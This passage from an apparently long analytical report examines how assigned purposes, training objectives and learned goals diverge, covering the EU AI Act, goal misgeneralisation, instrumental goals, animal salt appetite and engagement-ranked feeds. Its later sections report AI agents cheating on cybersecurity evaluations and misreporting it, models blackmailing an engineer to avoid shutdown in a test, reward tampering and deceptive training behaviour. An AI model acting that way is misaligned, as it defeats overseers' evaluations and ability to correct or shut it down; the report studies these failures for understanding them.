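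A regulator can therefore establish a purpose without knowing what the engineers privately intended. Suppose a company describes its chatbot as entertainment in the manual but advertises it for choosing between job applicants. The adverts count as well as the manual, so the company would find it hard to deny that it intended the chatbot for recruitment. It could then face stricter duties as the provider, because the Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk.

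The definition gives less weight to users. An employer might use a writing assistant to rank job applicants, even though its provider never offered it for that purpose. Article 25 of the Act shifts the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

The Act also mentions a system's objectives, which may differ from its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025) explains the difference. Objectives are internal to the system and concern the tasks it performs and their results. The intended purpose is "externally oriented" and includes the setting in which people will deploy the system and how they must operate it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

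The Commission's example is a company's virtual assistant. Its objectives might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. To serve that purpose, the assistant may need documents of the right length and format, and questions within the department's field. Whether it serves that purpose also depends on the instructions for use and on how the company fits the assistant into its other work.

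The assistant could therefore meet its objectives and still fail its purpose. If somebody loads last year's holiday policy, it may answer every question about that document correctly and mislead the department. Conversely, a mediocre assistant can serve its purpose if the staff check everything it produces.

The guidelines divide objectives into explicit and implicit ones. Developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward for the system to optimise. Implicit objectives can arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings, and observers may deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The Commission's term "objective" thus covers both the quantity that training is designed to raise and what the trained system pursues. These can differ. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025)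 argues that a system may pursue an imposed end by means that neither its makers nor its users intended. An auditor who reads that a system's objective is accuracy should ask whether somebody wrote that objective into the training or inferred it from the results.

### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

The management consultant Stafford Beer distrusted official purposes and held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", a maxim often shortened to POSIWID. In a 2001 lecture, published as Beer (2002), *What is cybernetics?*, he recommended this "bald fact" as a better starting point than claims of good intention, moral judgements or ignorance of the circumstances. Quality Digest quotes his advice that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions and the state they lead to.

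Beer's *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) gives the example of a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops as they were needed. The transfers were so slow that other parts of Beer's car failed before the garage had finished the first repair. The company might have seen this as a system for tying up as little money as possible in spare parts, while Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He accepted that the observer imputes the purpose, but this doesn't fit easily with "bald fact", because both sides could agree on how long each part took to arrive and still give the system different purposes.

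People use the maxim in at least two ways, which nelhage (2025) separates. The first is as advice to study what a system actually does rather than what people believe it does. For example, a programmer looking for a fault should check whether a component really records each message or is only supposed to. The second is to treat a persistent harmful pattern as evidence that the people in charge want it. The advice is almost a truism, as nelhage observes, but the inference about motives needs support from other evidence. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

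Scott Alexander (2025), in the Astral Codex Ten post *Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, objected that the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" turns failures and side effects into purposes. By that maxim, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds, and one purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. He also argued that people invoke the maxim mainly to present an institution's worst effect as its secret aim.

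Some readers replied that the hospital is a system for curing two-thirds of patients, given its budget and the available medicines. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander answers by asking which purpose predicts what the hospital will do. The hospital would probably accept a cheap and easy way to cure more people. If its cure rate were about to rise to 70%, it would not consider a plan to bring the rate back down. The same test works against Beer's remark that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the nuclear programme, but someone who assumes it is trying to will predict its behaviour much better than someone who doesn't.

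This is a good answer, though it shows what the hospital pursues, which is a want and not yet an assigned purpose. The two go together in a hospital because the people who set its purpose also run it, but a passive object can have an assigned purpose without having wants. Artiga mentions evidence that bug zappers, which people buy to get rid of mosquitoes, are bad at killing them and may even increase their numbers nearby. The zapper does not adapt, so watching it will never reveal that it is for killing mosquitoes, though watching a customer return one to the shop might.

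Results can still be evidence of a hidden purpose when an honest failure would look different. Suppose a supermarket's till makes ten mistakes, all in the shop's favour. If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to go either way, this would happen only once in 1,024 times. The pattern needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as a single fault in how the till applies discounts. The deaths at the hospital, however, are almost no evidence of its motives on their own, because a hospital doing its best would also lose many patients.

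It also matters whether anyone knows about a bad result and could easily prevent it. If the managers learn about the till and don't fix it for a year, the excuse about discounts becomes less believable. Even then, they may be lazy rather than greedy. Alexander accepts that we should consider a hidden purpose when a system keeps failing and nobody changes it, but objects to a slogan that makes hidden purpose the only explanation.

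The choice of boundary can also suggest a purpose that nobody has. In Alexander's account of San Francisco, some groups build shelters for homeless people, while others oppose measures that force people into them. Each group does roughly what it claims to do. Someone who treats them all as one system might conclude that its purpose is to preserve homelessness. Ackoff's two light switches, taken together, similarly seem to have the purpose of flickering endlessly.

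Another variant of the maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it rewards people for doing. This excludes side effects such as the carbon dioxide from buses, which bus companies don't reward drivers for producing. Reward schemes are also often written down, so outsiders can inspect them and press for changes. But some systems, such as kettles, don't reward anyone, and managers can choose rewards badly. If the fruit packer pays operators for each crate the robot fills, they may speed up the belt until it bruises the pears, which the packer doesn't want. Rewards can also serve a further end, as when a political party pays its fundraisers for donations because it needs money to win elections. Rewards are better evidence of what a system's staff will do than of the purpose its owner gives it.

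### When the assigners disagree

*Axioms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP)* (2016) recommends considering a system in the context of its users, because they, not its designers, give it its purpose. The EU's definition starts from the provider. Both can be right if a claim about purpose specifies whose purpose it is. Just as a need is for some end in some circumstances, an assigned purpose has the form "person A has end E for system S at time t". The fruit robot can therefore have three purposes at once: its manufacturer may have built it to sort small objects of any kind, the packer bought it to sort fruit, and the night shift may use it to carry crates.

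Relativising the claim doesn't settle whose purpose should prevail. That depends on ownership, contracts and authority, which can't be discovered by studying the robot. An owner can usually forbid the night shift to use it for carrying crates, and a law can forbid the owner to use it for something worse. Artiga's condition that the agent must have control excludes a passer-by who thinks the robot would make a good coat stand, but it doesn't exclude the packer or the night shift, since both have some control.

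A is often more than one person. *Doing Things with Things* points out that designers, makers and users commonly work in groups, which is a problem for any theory that bases function on intention. Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, suggested asking whether a system would willingly switch to producing its good effects without its bad ones. The hospital would. Alexander then imagines a charity that could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, the junior staff and the donors would make the switch, but the chief executive wouldn't, and what the charity does is a compromise between them. Listing what each of them wants from the charity may be more accurate than looking for one purpose behind the compromise.

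*Systems Thinking About Purpose* (Lewis, 2002) applies the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purposes to the people inside a system, and counts only people's own purposes as intrinsic. An alarm clock then has only an extrinsic purpose, while a football team, or an information system that includes its staff, can have both kinds. A software company that studies only the customer's official specification may therefore miss the purposes of the clerks who will use the program.

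### Building for intentions that nobody can observe

Software engineers have to identify a system's purpose before there is a system to observe. In requirements engineering, they work out what a planned system should do. For decades, researchers in the field have described requirements as the goals of "stakeholders", the people with an interest in the system. Jureta (2017), in *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering*, starts from the premise that nobody can know another person's intentions. Someone who orders coffee with a friend may want the coffee, or may want the conversation and order a cup to be polite. Asking them provides more evidence of what they want, but can't prove it.

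Jureta draws six problems from this premise and the way people plan for things that don't exist yet.

| Problem | Why the stated goal may mislead | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verifiable | Nobody can check it against the person's actual intention | Rewrite it as a hypothesis that others can test |
| Uncertain | It concerns what the person will want later | Test it soon, and record its age and the risk that it is wrong |
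| Speculative | The person has never experienced anything like the system | Let them try a prototype, and have engineers do the users' work themselves |
| Expiring | The person's wishes change while the engineers build | Test again when there are signs of change |
| Distorted | The person may not be telling the whole truth | Look for inconsistencies and test early |
| Incomplete | The person leaves out what seems obvious to them | Let early trials bring out the omissions |

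One of Jureta's examples comes from a company that matched businesses with road hauliers. One requirement was that the system remove the bias brokers introduced into prices. Restated as a hypothesis, this requirement was that customers would pay less through the system than brokers had charged for similar loads. Another requirement was that customers would enter details of their own freight, vehicles and drivers, which the team could test by giving a few customers a prototype. Later, some stakeholders asked for features to let the company's own staff enter the details instead, which suggested that the requirement was going out of date.

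These tests can reveal that a specification recorded the wrong purpose. A system built to such a specification may meet every requirement and still disappoint the people who wanted it. Testing a prototype lets the engineers find the mistake while it is still easy to fix.

Jureta's premise is stronger than necessary for the argument. We can't be certain what other people intend, but evidence can make some intentions far more probable than others, and a designer rarely needs certainty. Replacing goals with hypotheses doesn't remove intentions either. The prediction about freight prices is a requirement only because somebody wanted lower prices. The team could also have tested whether the system would make brokers richer, and no experiment could have determined which result they should aim for. Jureta presents the argument as exploratory and supports it with personal experience of about a dozen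 products, not a controlled comparison. The practical advice still holds, because a customer who tries a bad prototype will often discover a purpose they had not thought to mention.

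## How an assigned purpose becomes, or fails to become, a system's own goal

A fruit packer can know exactly what a sorting robot is for and still get one that pursues something else. An engineer must turn the packer's purpose into an objective, the score that training is designed to raise. Training then gives the robot a learned goal, which is whatever it comes to pursue. AI researchers call the match between purpose and objective "outer alignment" and the match between objective and learned goal "inner alignment". The robot's behavior also depends on its beliefs and abilities.

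| Link | What might go wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to objective | The score counts fruit in crates, whichever crate it lands in | Check whether a badly sorted crate scores well |
| Objective to learned goal | The apple crate always stood on the left in training, so the robot learned to put apples on the left | Swap the crates |
| Learned goal to behaviour | The robot pursues sorted fruit, but a dirty camera makes apples look like pears | Clean the camera |

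In all three cases, the packer could complain about apples in the pear crate. But a better score won't help if the camera is dirty, so it is worth finding the faulty link before fixing anything.

### From a purpose to a score

Even a score that accounts for the right crate can miss part of the purpose. Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* reviews three kinds of error that Pan and colleagues identified in 2022. In misweighting, the score includes the right properties but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by counting both speed and bruises but hardly penalising bruises. In ontological misspecification, the score represents the same idea by different properties, as when the packer judges ripeness by firmness but the score uses colour. In scope misspecification, the score measures the right property in too few places, for example by counting bruises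 only on the top layer.

Each error needs its own check. Misweighting shows up when the packer prefers one of two crates but the other scores higher. Someone has to squeeze the fruit that scored well to find out whether colour is a good substitute for firmness, and empty the crate to find the hidden bruises. These checks take time, which is probably why the engineer chose the simpler score.

A robot may also be able to raise its score without touching any fruit. Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish changing the reward function from falsifying its inputs. The robot might change the function by editing the program that counts sorted fruit, or falsify the inputs by holding a picture of a full crate in front of the camera. The packer could detect either by comparing the score with a count the robot cannot influence.

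### When a robot's goal matches its owner's

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues give a formal account of when a robot's goal matches a person's. In their framework, a purpose is what the person wants, described without reference to any particular environment, or "domain". The robot's internal counterpart is a desire. Each becomes a more specific goal in a given domain. For example, the purpose of having one to three fruits in a container might become apples in a basket in one domain and pears in a carrier bag in another.

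People and robots have different senses, so the same full crate produces different observations in each. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore link purposes to desires through the physical states that satisfy them. In simplified notation, if S is the set of possible states of a domain, the two sets to compare are:

S_human = {s ∈ S : h(s) ∈ P}

S_robot = {s ∈ S : r(s) ∈ D}

Here h(s) is the person's representation of state s after observing it, and P is the set of representations that serve the purpose. The robot's representation of s is r(s), and D is the set of representations that satisfy its desire. The desire is fully aligned with the purpose in that domain if S_human = S_robot, meaning that exactly the same states satisfy both. A partial match may still make the robot useful, and Baldassarre and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap.

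Suppose the packer wants a crate of apples with no pears in it. The packer checks by emptying the crate, but the robot's camera sees only the top layer. A crate with pears hidden under the apples satisfies the robot's desire but not the packer's purpose. A crate containing only apples satisfies the purpose but not the desire if the robot mistakes a yellow apple on top for a pear. If 90 crates in 100 satisfy both, 8 satisfy only the desire and 2 satisfy only the purpose, the overlap is 90%.

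But that figure describes crates from ordinary work. A robot that keeps learning might discover that burying pears is quicker than carrying them to the other crate, and would then fill far more crates that way. An overlap measured before this discovery would greatly overstate how well the robot serves the packer afterwards.

The sets can also match when the robot and the packer disagree about which outcomes are better. Both might count any crate with at least 30 apples as a success, though only the packer cares whether it holds 30 or 60. The framework addresses this with "missions", which are desires that the robot learns from a person's purpose. An alignment function φ connects each point m in the mission to a point in the purpose, and m inherits that point's utility:

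u_robot(m) = u_human(φ(m))

This makes a mission aligned by definition. The practical question is whether φ is correct, meaning whether the crates the robot represents as full are the ones the packer would call full. Baldassarre and colleagues describe the problem from the viewpoint of someone who can observe the person, the robot's controller and the world, but a real packer sees only the crates and has to infer the rest.

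The latest version of the framework divides the problem into four parts: aligning the robot's internal ends with people's, arbitrating between several ends, turning an abstract end into a goal in a particular domain, and acquiring the skill to reach it. Arbitration can go wrong even if each end is fine by itself. In a hypothetical example, a robot has a mission to be near smiling people during the day and a built-in desire to recharge. It adds up their utilities, each weighted by a priority. With a priority of 10 for the mission and 2 for charging, it visits people all day, risks a flat battery and disturbs a sleeper at night. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and adds a penalty for approaching people at night, and the robot balances its visits with recharging.

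The new priorities don't guarantee this balance. If both utilities run from 0 to 1 and the robot goes wherever the weighted total is currently highest, a smiling person can be worth 5 and the charger at most 2, so the robot could stay with the person until its battery is flat. It would leave to recharge if it planned far enough ahead to predict that a flat battery would end its visits, but then it wouldn't need a built-in desire for charge.

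### Needs that a designer builds in

A hardwired desire, which Baldassarre and colleagues call a "need", starts as a purpose assigned by the designer and becomes a want once the robot acts on it. Whether it is also a need in this report's sense depends on what happens if the desire goes unmet.

A desire to recharge passes this test, since the robot stops without charge. But Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a museum robot with a "social need" to engage visitors. This is a want rather than a need, because the robot would still run in an empty building.

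The difference matters if someone uses "need" in one sense to support a claim in the other. A designer could remove a museum robot's need for company with a software update, but no update could let the robot run without energy. Yet if the museum says that its robot "needs company", this sounds like a fact about what is good for the robot. The latest version of the framework also calls the robot's internal ends, hardwired or learned, "purposes", so readers now have to be careful with that word too.

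Faudemay (2016), in *AGI and reflexivity*, describes a proposal by the AI researcher Joscha Bach to derive all of a system's goals from a set of needs, including energy, cooling, computing power, communication with others and new knowledge. A shortfall in any of these creates a goal, with varying urgency. Faudemay thinks this may avoid the problems of specifying goals directly. But a designer still has to choose the needs and decide how much each one matters, so much of the difficulty remains. Such a system would also want continued power from the start, whatever its owner intended to use the system for.

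### Goals that training leaves behind

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives an influential account of how a system's learned goal can differ from the objective used to train it. It considers cases in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some end. It calls that end the "mesa-objective" and the quantity that training scores the "base objective". Training selects systems by how well they perform during training, so if two mesa-objectives lead to the same performance there, training gives no reason to expect one over the other, though they may lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. The paper also warns that a system might behave well in training just to avoid being modified.

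Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simpler version of the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored it and ran to the end.

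The objective correctly rewarded the agents only for getting the coin. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so both goals fitted the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues called the result goal misgeneralisation, which differs from an ordinary failure in new surroundings because the agent stays competent. The agents may not have been seeking the end of the level, since a habit of moving right would look much the same. A level where the agents had to go left first to reach the end would help to distinguish the two explanations.

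Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Separating outcomes that occurred together in training can therefore both reveal the failure and reduce it. But a designer first has to notice that the outcomes are linked, and a warehouse or a collection of internet text contains far more accidental links than a simple video game.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went on collecting keys they had no use for, so collecting keys seemed to have become a goal in itself rather than a means of opening chests.

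*A General Theory of Intelligence*, a book on the design of thinking machines, calls this kind of change "goal alienation". It distinguishes original goals, which someone imposes on a system, from derivative goals, which the system produces itself. A system derives goal B from goal A when it believes that B will help it reach A. It then processes B independently of A, because tracking the origin of every goal would take too much memory and time. The system may therefore continue to pursue B even if the belief turns out to be false or it gives up A. For example, a fruit-sorting robot that learned to clear the belt before sorting might still clear it on days when there is nothing to sort.

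The book describes a partial safeguard in NARS, the reasoning system it presents. Before NARS acts on a newly derived goal, it updates a number that represents how desirable an event is in light of all the goals it has considered, and it pursues only the events with high values. This makes NARS less likely to pursue one goal at the expense of a more important one, but it doesn't ensure that a derived goal still serves its original end.

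According to the book, goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, because a system that adopted only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be as rigid as a conventional computer program. Goal alienation also has benefits, since many people play music or do science for its own sake, whatever purpose these activities once served. But the claim of inevitability seems too strong, because a robot could periodically check whether its most consequential goals still serve the ends they came from, without checking every goal or demanding proof. More practically, the book concludes that controlling a system's original goals is not enough, because its experience also affects which goals it derives from them.

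### How often AI agents cheat

Recent tests of AI agents show how a learned goal can depart from instructions in more realistic work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they have to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. It counts a shortcut as cheating if the rules ban it or it falls outside the task's scope. The designers' purpose is to measure what a model can do within those limits, so a flag obtained by cheating is no use to them.

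Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's Claude models got round the restrictions on their test environment.

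The Decoder also quotes AISI's view that a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affects how much it cheats, so capability alone doesn't explain the cheating. Training could have led models to cheat if it rewarded them for finishing tasks and rarely checked how they did it. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" would then have earned nearly the same reward, much as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. But some cheating may come from the last link in the chain, where a model that wants to follow the rules misunderstands them, just as a robot with a dirty camera may put pears in the wrong crate.

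Asking the model is a poor way to tell these explanations apart. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged the action, it often said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a misunderstanding. A better test would be to state the rule more clearly, confirm that the model can repeat it correctly, and see whether it still cheats.

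A low cheating rate is also ambiguous because it may reflect skill as well as respect for the rules. A model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to take a shortcut. Researchers could separate skill from respect for the rules by comparing models on tasks that none of them can finish without cheating.

### Training that carries over to new situations

If a learned goal depends on what training happened to include, developers need to know which kinds of training carry over to situations that weren't included. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a test from the previous year that put models in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

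Training a model on examples that closely resembled the test improved its scores on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. The model had learned to behave well in one kind of story, a much narrower goal than its developers intended.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training examples that looked less like the test. In these, a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives advice. Training older Claude models to give good advice reduced their own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

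The reasoning in the examples seems to matter as well. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Clauday's short summary of the research, reports that training on responses that included ethical deliberation reduced blackmail from 22% to 3%, while the same responses without the deliberation reduced it only to 15%. It also reports that 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of ethical advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test.

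The best explanation is probably that the advice taught the models something general enough to apply to their own choices. A less reassuring possibility is that it taught them to recognise ethical dilemmas and give the approved response. The two possibilities would lead to different behaviour in ordinary work where nothing marks a choice as a moral one, such as a long coding task in which an agent could quietly disable a check.

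Anthropic's public summary, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test, while Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the test was to have something vivid to show policymakers. The test was never meant to measure how often models misbehave in normal use.

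Later training might also undo the improvement. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a separate study of using AI to improve alignment training, didn't test whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because a model that first learns to respect rules might then spend months earning reward for finishing tasks. The paper also acknowledges that its evaluations only approximate real-world misalignment.

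The original misbehaviour may not have come from an objective that anyone chose. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. Early training teaches a model to predict text, including text of this kind, so the model can pick up patterns of behaviour that serve neither its designer's purpose nor its user's.

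### Means that almost any end requires

A system can also acquire instrumental goals, which are outcomes it pursues as a means to something else. Suppose the fruit robot has 60 units of charge and sorts one piece of fruit per time step, using one unit per piece. A trip to the charger and back takes 20 steps and leaves it with 200 units. If the robot plans 50 steps ahead, it does best to ignore the charger and sort 50 pieces. If it plans 200 steps ahead, it can sort only 60 pieces without charging, but 180 if it charges first. Charging first lets it sort more fruit whenever it plans more than 80 steps ahead.

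This calculation doesn't depend on sorting fruit. A robot that rolled pears off the belt at the same rate would have the same reason to charge. Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 generalised this reasoning, arguing that capable agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving themselves and protecting their goals from change. Turner and colleagues later worked out conditions under which seeking power is the best strategy, because keeping more options open helps with many objectives. There are exceptions, such as a robot whose only goal is to be switched off by noon, which would have little reason to recharge.

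*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* finds that this research mostly treats harmful instrumental goals as failures, caused either by a badly specified objective or by a learned goal that generalised wrongly. On this view, the remedy is to correct the specification or the generalisation.

Fourie instead argues that instrumental goals follow from imposing an end on an artefact. The argument uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for a given end to be achieved. A wooden bed has to be stable and roughly flat because someone wants to sleep on it, not because the wood itself has that aim. Similarly, if a company rewards an AI system for long-term planning and then deploys it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its task, even if nobody listed that as a goal.

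Fourie adds that some instrumental behaviour may arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market for another reason and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. In an AI system, the training data, a user's request and the surrounding software may combine in ways nobody planned. Fourie concludes that developers can't eliminate instrumental goals as they would a software bug, and should manage them by limiting what systems can do and how far ahead they plan.

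Hypothetical necessity establishes that the robot needs charge to sort 180 pieces of fruit, but this argument also requires that the robot want charge. A system acquires an instrumental goal only if it discovers the connection between means and end and can act on it, or if training rewarded the means directly. The argument is therefore stronger for systems that plan well than for complex artefacts in general.

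The two readings are also more compatible than Fourie suggests. If the robot shoves a worker aside to reach its charger, its behaviour may follow from the end the engineer imposed. It is still a failure, because the packer never wanted fruit sorted at the cost of injuries and the engineer left this out of the score. Many software bugs also follow strictly from what a programmer wrote. But Fourie is right that repairing every link would not remove instrumental goals. A perfectly aligned robot would still go to its charger, as the packer would want.

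The blackmail test shows why the kind of instrumental behaviour matters. Blackmail could be an instrumental strategy, since a model can't finish its task after someone shuts it down. If Anthropic's explanation is correct, however, the behaviour was closer to Fourie's accidental kind, and the model was imitating stories about evil AI that the test happened to resemble. Researchers could help to distinguish the two by telling the model that another copy will finish its task. A model protecting its task should then have much less reason to blackmail anyone, while a model imitating fiction should be affected more by rewriting the scenario so that it no longer resembles science fiction.

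Shortening a system's plans would reduce instrumental goals that depend on looking ahead. But if the fruit robot never plans more than 80 steps ahead, it has no reason of its own to recharge, so somebody has to plug it in. A packer might accept that arrangement. An AI company would find it harder to accept, because customers use agents largely for long tasks. The further ahead an agent plans, the more reasons it has to keep itself running.

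## When needs, wants and purposes conflict

If needs, wants and assigned purposes are different kinds of goal, one should sometimes change while the others don't. Some of the clearest examples come from animals that lack a nutrient, because an experimenter can create a need and then watch whether a want follows.

### Hungers that match a need, and needs without a hunger

The adrenal glands make aldosterone, a hormone that helps the kidneys retain sodium. A rat without these glands loses sodium in its urine and will die unless it gets extra salt. In 1936 the biologist Curt Richter showed that such rats develop a voracious appetite for salt, which keeps them alive. Stellar and Epstein (1991), in *Neuroendocrine Factors in Salt Appetite*, credit Richter with showing the same in humans in 1940. He and Lawson Wilkins published the case of a three-year-old boy with failing adrenal glands who had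 been keeping himself alive by eating salt. A hospital put the boy on an ordinary diet, and he died within about a week.

Removing the glands changed what the rats needed, and their wants changed to match. Rats don't have to learn that salt helps before their wants change. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a certain metal lever appeared just before a squirt of liquid about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats began to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that mimic the effects of sodium deficiency. When the lever appeared the next day, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted that much salt without disgust. The attraction partly faded once their sodium levels recovered.

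Other hungers seem to require experience. *Restriction of dietary protein leads to conditioned protein preference* describes rats that lacked lysine, a component of protein. The rats took about 30 minutes to start consuming more lysine, which suggests that they had to learn from its effects.

Some needs produce no matching hunger. *Observations on the Feeding Behaviour of Rats and Chicks* (Tribe, 1954) describes an experiment in which seven rats ate a diet without vitamin E for eight weeks, until blood tests showed that they were deficient. For the next three weeks, each rat could choose between that diet and the same diet with the vitamin added. They ate an average of 3.5 grams a day of the food with vitamin E and 3.8 grams of the food without it.

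Twelve of Tribe's chicks ate food without vitamin E until half had died of a brain disease that the deficiency causes. The six survivors then had a choice of foods and showed no preference for the one with the vitamin. Three of them developed the disease during the trial.

Rats short of B vitamins, by contrast, nearly always choose food that contains them. Tribe's explanation is that B vitamins quickly improve a deficient rat's appetite and digestion, so the rat can connect feeling better with what it has just eaten. Vitamin E probably works too slowly for that. On this account, a want follows even a serious need only if the animal has some signal to link them.

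Less is known about people. *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* (Alanazi, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sodium appears to be the only vitamin or mineral for which anyone since the Second World War has tested experimentally whether people's intake adjusts to their needs. Some reviews state that human intake doesn't adjust this way, but Alanazi and colleagues point out that these reviews cite no evidence for that claim. They suggest giving people vitamin C pills or a placebo to test whether the pills reduce their appetite for fruit and vegetables.

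Even salt appetite matches need only roughly. In 1943 Rice and Richter gave healthy rats a hormone that acts like aldosterone, and the rats took more salt, though they had lost none. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, describes several other mismatches. Rats tolerate a small deficit without seeking salt. After a low-sodium diet and a drug that makes them excrete sodium, they can take more than they need. In one experiment, rats lost 1.5 units of sodium in a day and drank 3.5 units when they got the chance. But rats that had to work for salt after similar treatment took only about 1.7 units. Like the weighted doors in the mink experiments, the work requirement measured how much salt the rats wanted enough to work for, which was close to what they needed.

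The want can also outlast the need. In another experiment that Rowland describes, researchers gave salt-depleted rats at least as much salt as they had lost. Some rats tasted the salt, and others received it directly into the stomach, but both groups had the same amount in their bodies. In a later test, the rats that had tasted it drank about 2 millilitres of salt solution. The others drank about 3 millilitres when tested within four hours.

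### Wanting and needing in the brain

*"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* (Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues, 2022) pooled published brain-imaging studies to look for a similar separation in people. In the wanting studies (21 articles, 3,306 participants), a cue told people that they could win a reward and prompted them to try. In the needing studies (16 articles, 733 participants), hungry people saw, smelled or tasted food.

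Wanting consistently activated the ventral tegmental area, a source of the chemical messenger dopamine, and the striatum and pallidum, which help select and drive actions. Needing most consistently activated the middle of the insula, which processes signals from inside the body. Bosulu and colleagues conclude that a need can influence which option a person chooses but doesn't move them to act unless a cue also makes the needed thing "wanted".

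The comparison can't fully support this conclusion. The rewards in the wanting studies were mostly money or points, while those in the needing studies were food. Bosulu and colleagues argue that the type of reward matters less than the task, but the tasks differed too. People in the wanting studies acted to win something, while many in the needing studies only looked at food or tasted it. A better study would show the same people the same food when they are hungry and when they are full, and have them work for it in only half of the trials.

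The studies of needing also covered only hunger, which people can feel. If a person lacked vitamin E and their brain didn't register it, a brain scan would show no sign of the lack, but they would still need the vitamin. The study therefore compares two brain reactions, not a want with a need in the sense used here.

Experiments on rats leave dopamine's role in salt appetite unclear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, had no effect on salt appetite. Robinson and Berridge had found a large rise in activity in the same region when salt-depleted rats saw the salt lever. Both results could be right if the region is active during the want but isn't necessary for it, or if drinking salt and approaching a sign of salt depend on different mechanisms.

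### Feeds that people keep reading

A social media feed adapts to its user's wants, which a rat's surroundings don't usually do for the rat. Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, reply or keep reading. This ranking treats engagement as revealed preference.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested that assumption on Twitter. They compared users' responses to posts selected by the platform's engagement-based algorithm with their responses to posts they would have seen in a newest-first feed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose.

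People may have told the researchers what sounded respectable, since few would admit to enjoying posts that insult their opponents. But if they do enjoy these posts, it is harder to explain why they say the posts make them feel worse about other people. The finding about preference is also limited to political posts, and an algorithm might be much better at choosing other kinds of posts, such as recipes.

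Milli and colleagues also considered ranking posts by what users say they want. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. If people need to see opposing arguments, they may not get what they need from either ranking.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain how engagement can rise while users become worse off. They model each user as having both impulsive and deliberate preferences. A user may keep scrolling on impulse after the feed stops being worthwhile, even though their deliberate preference would be to leave.

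In a simplified version, the first post is worthwhile, and after each worthwhile post there is another with probability q. Once they run out, the user continues to each further post on impulse with probability p. A worthwhile post is worth v to the deliberate side, and reading any post costs c in time. On average, the user reads

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

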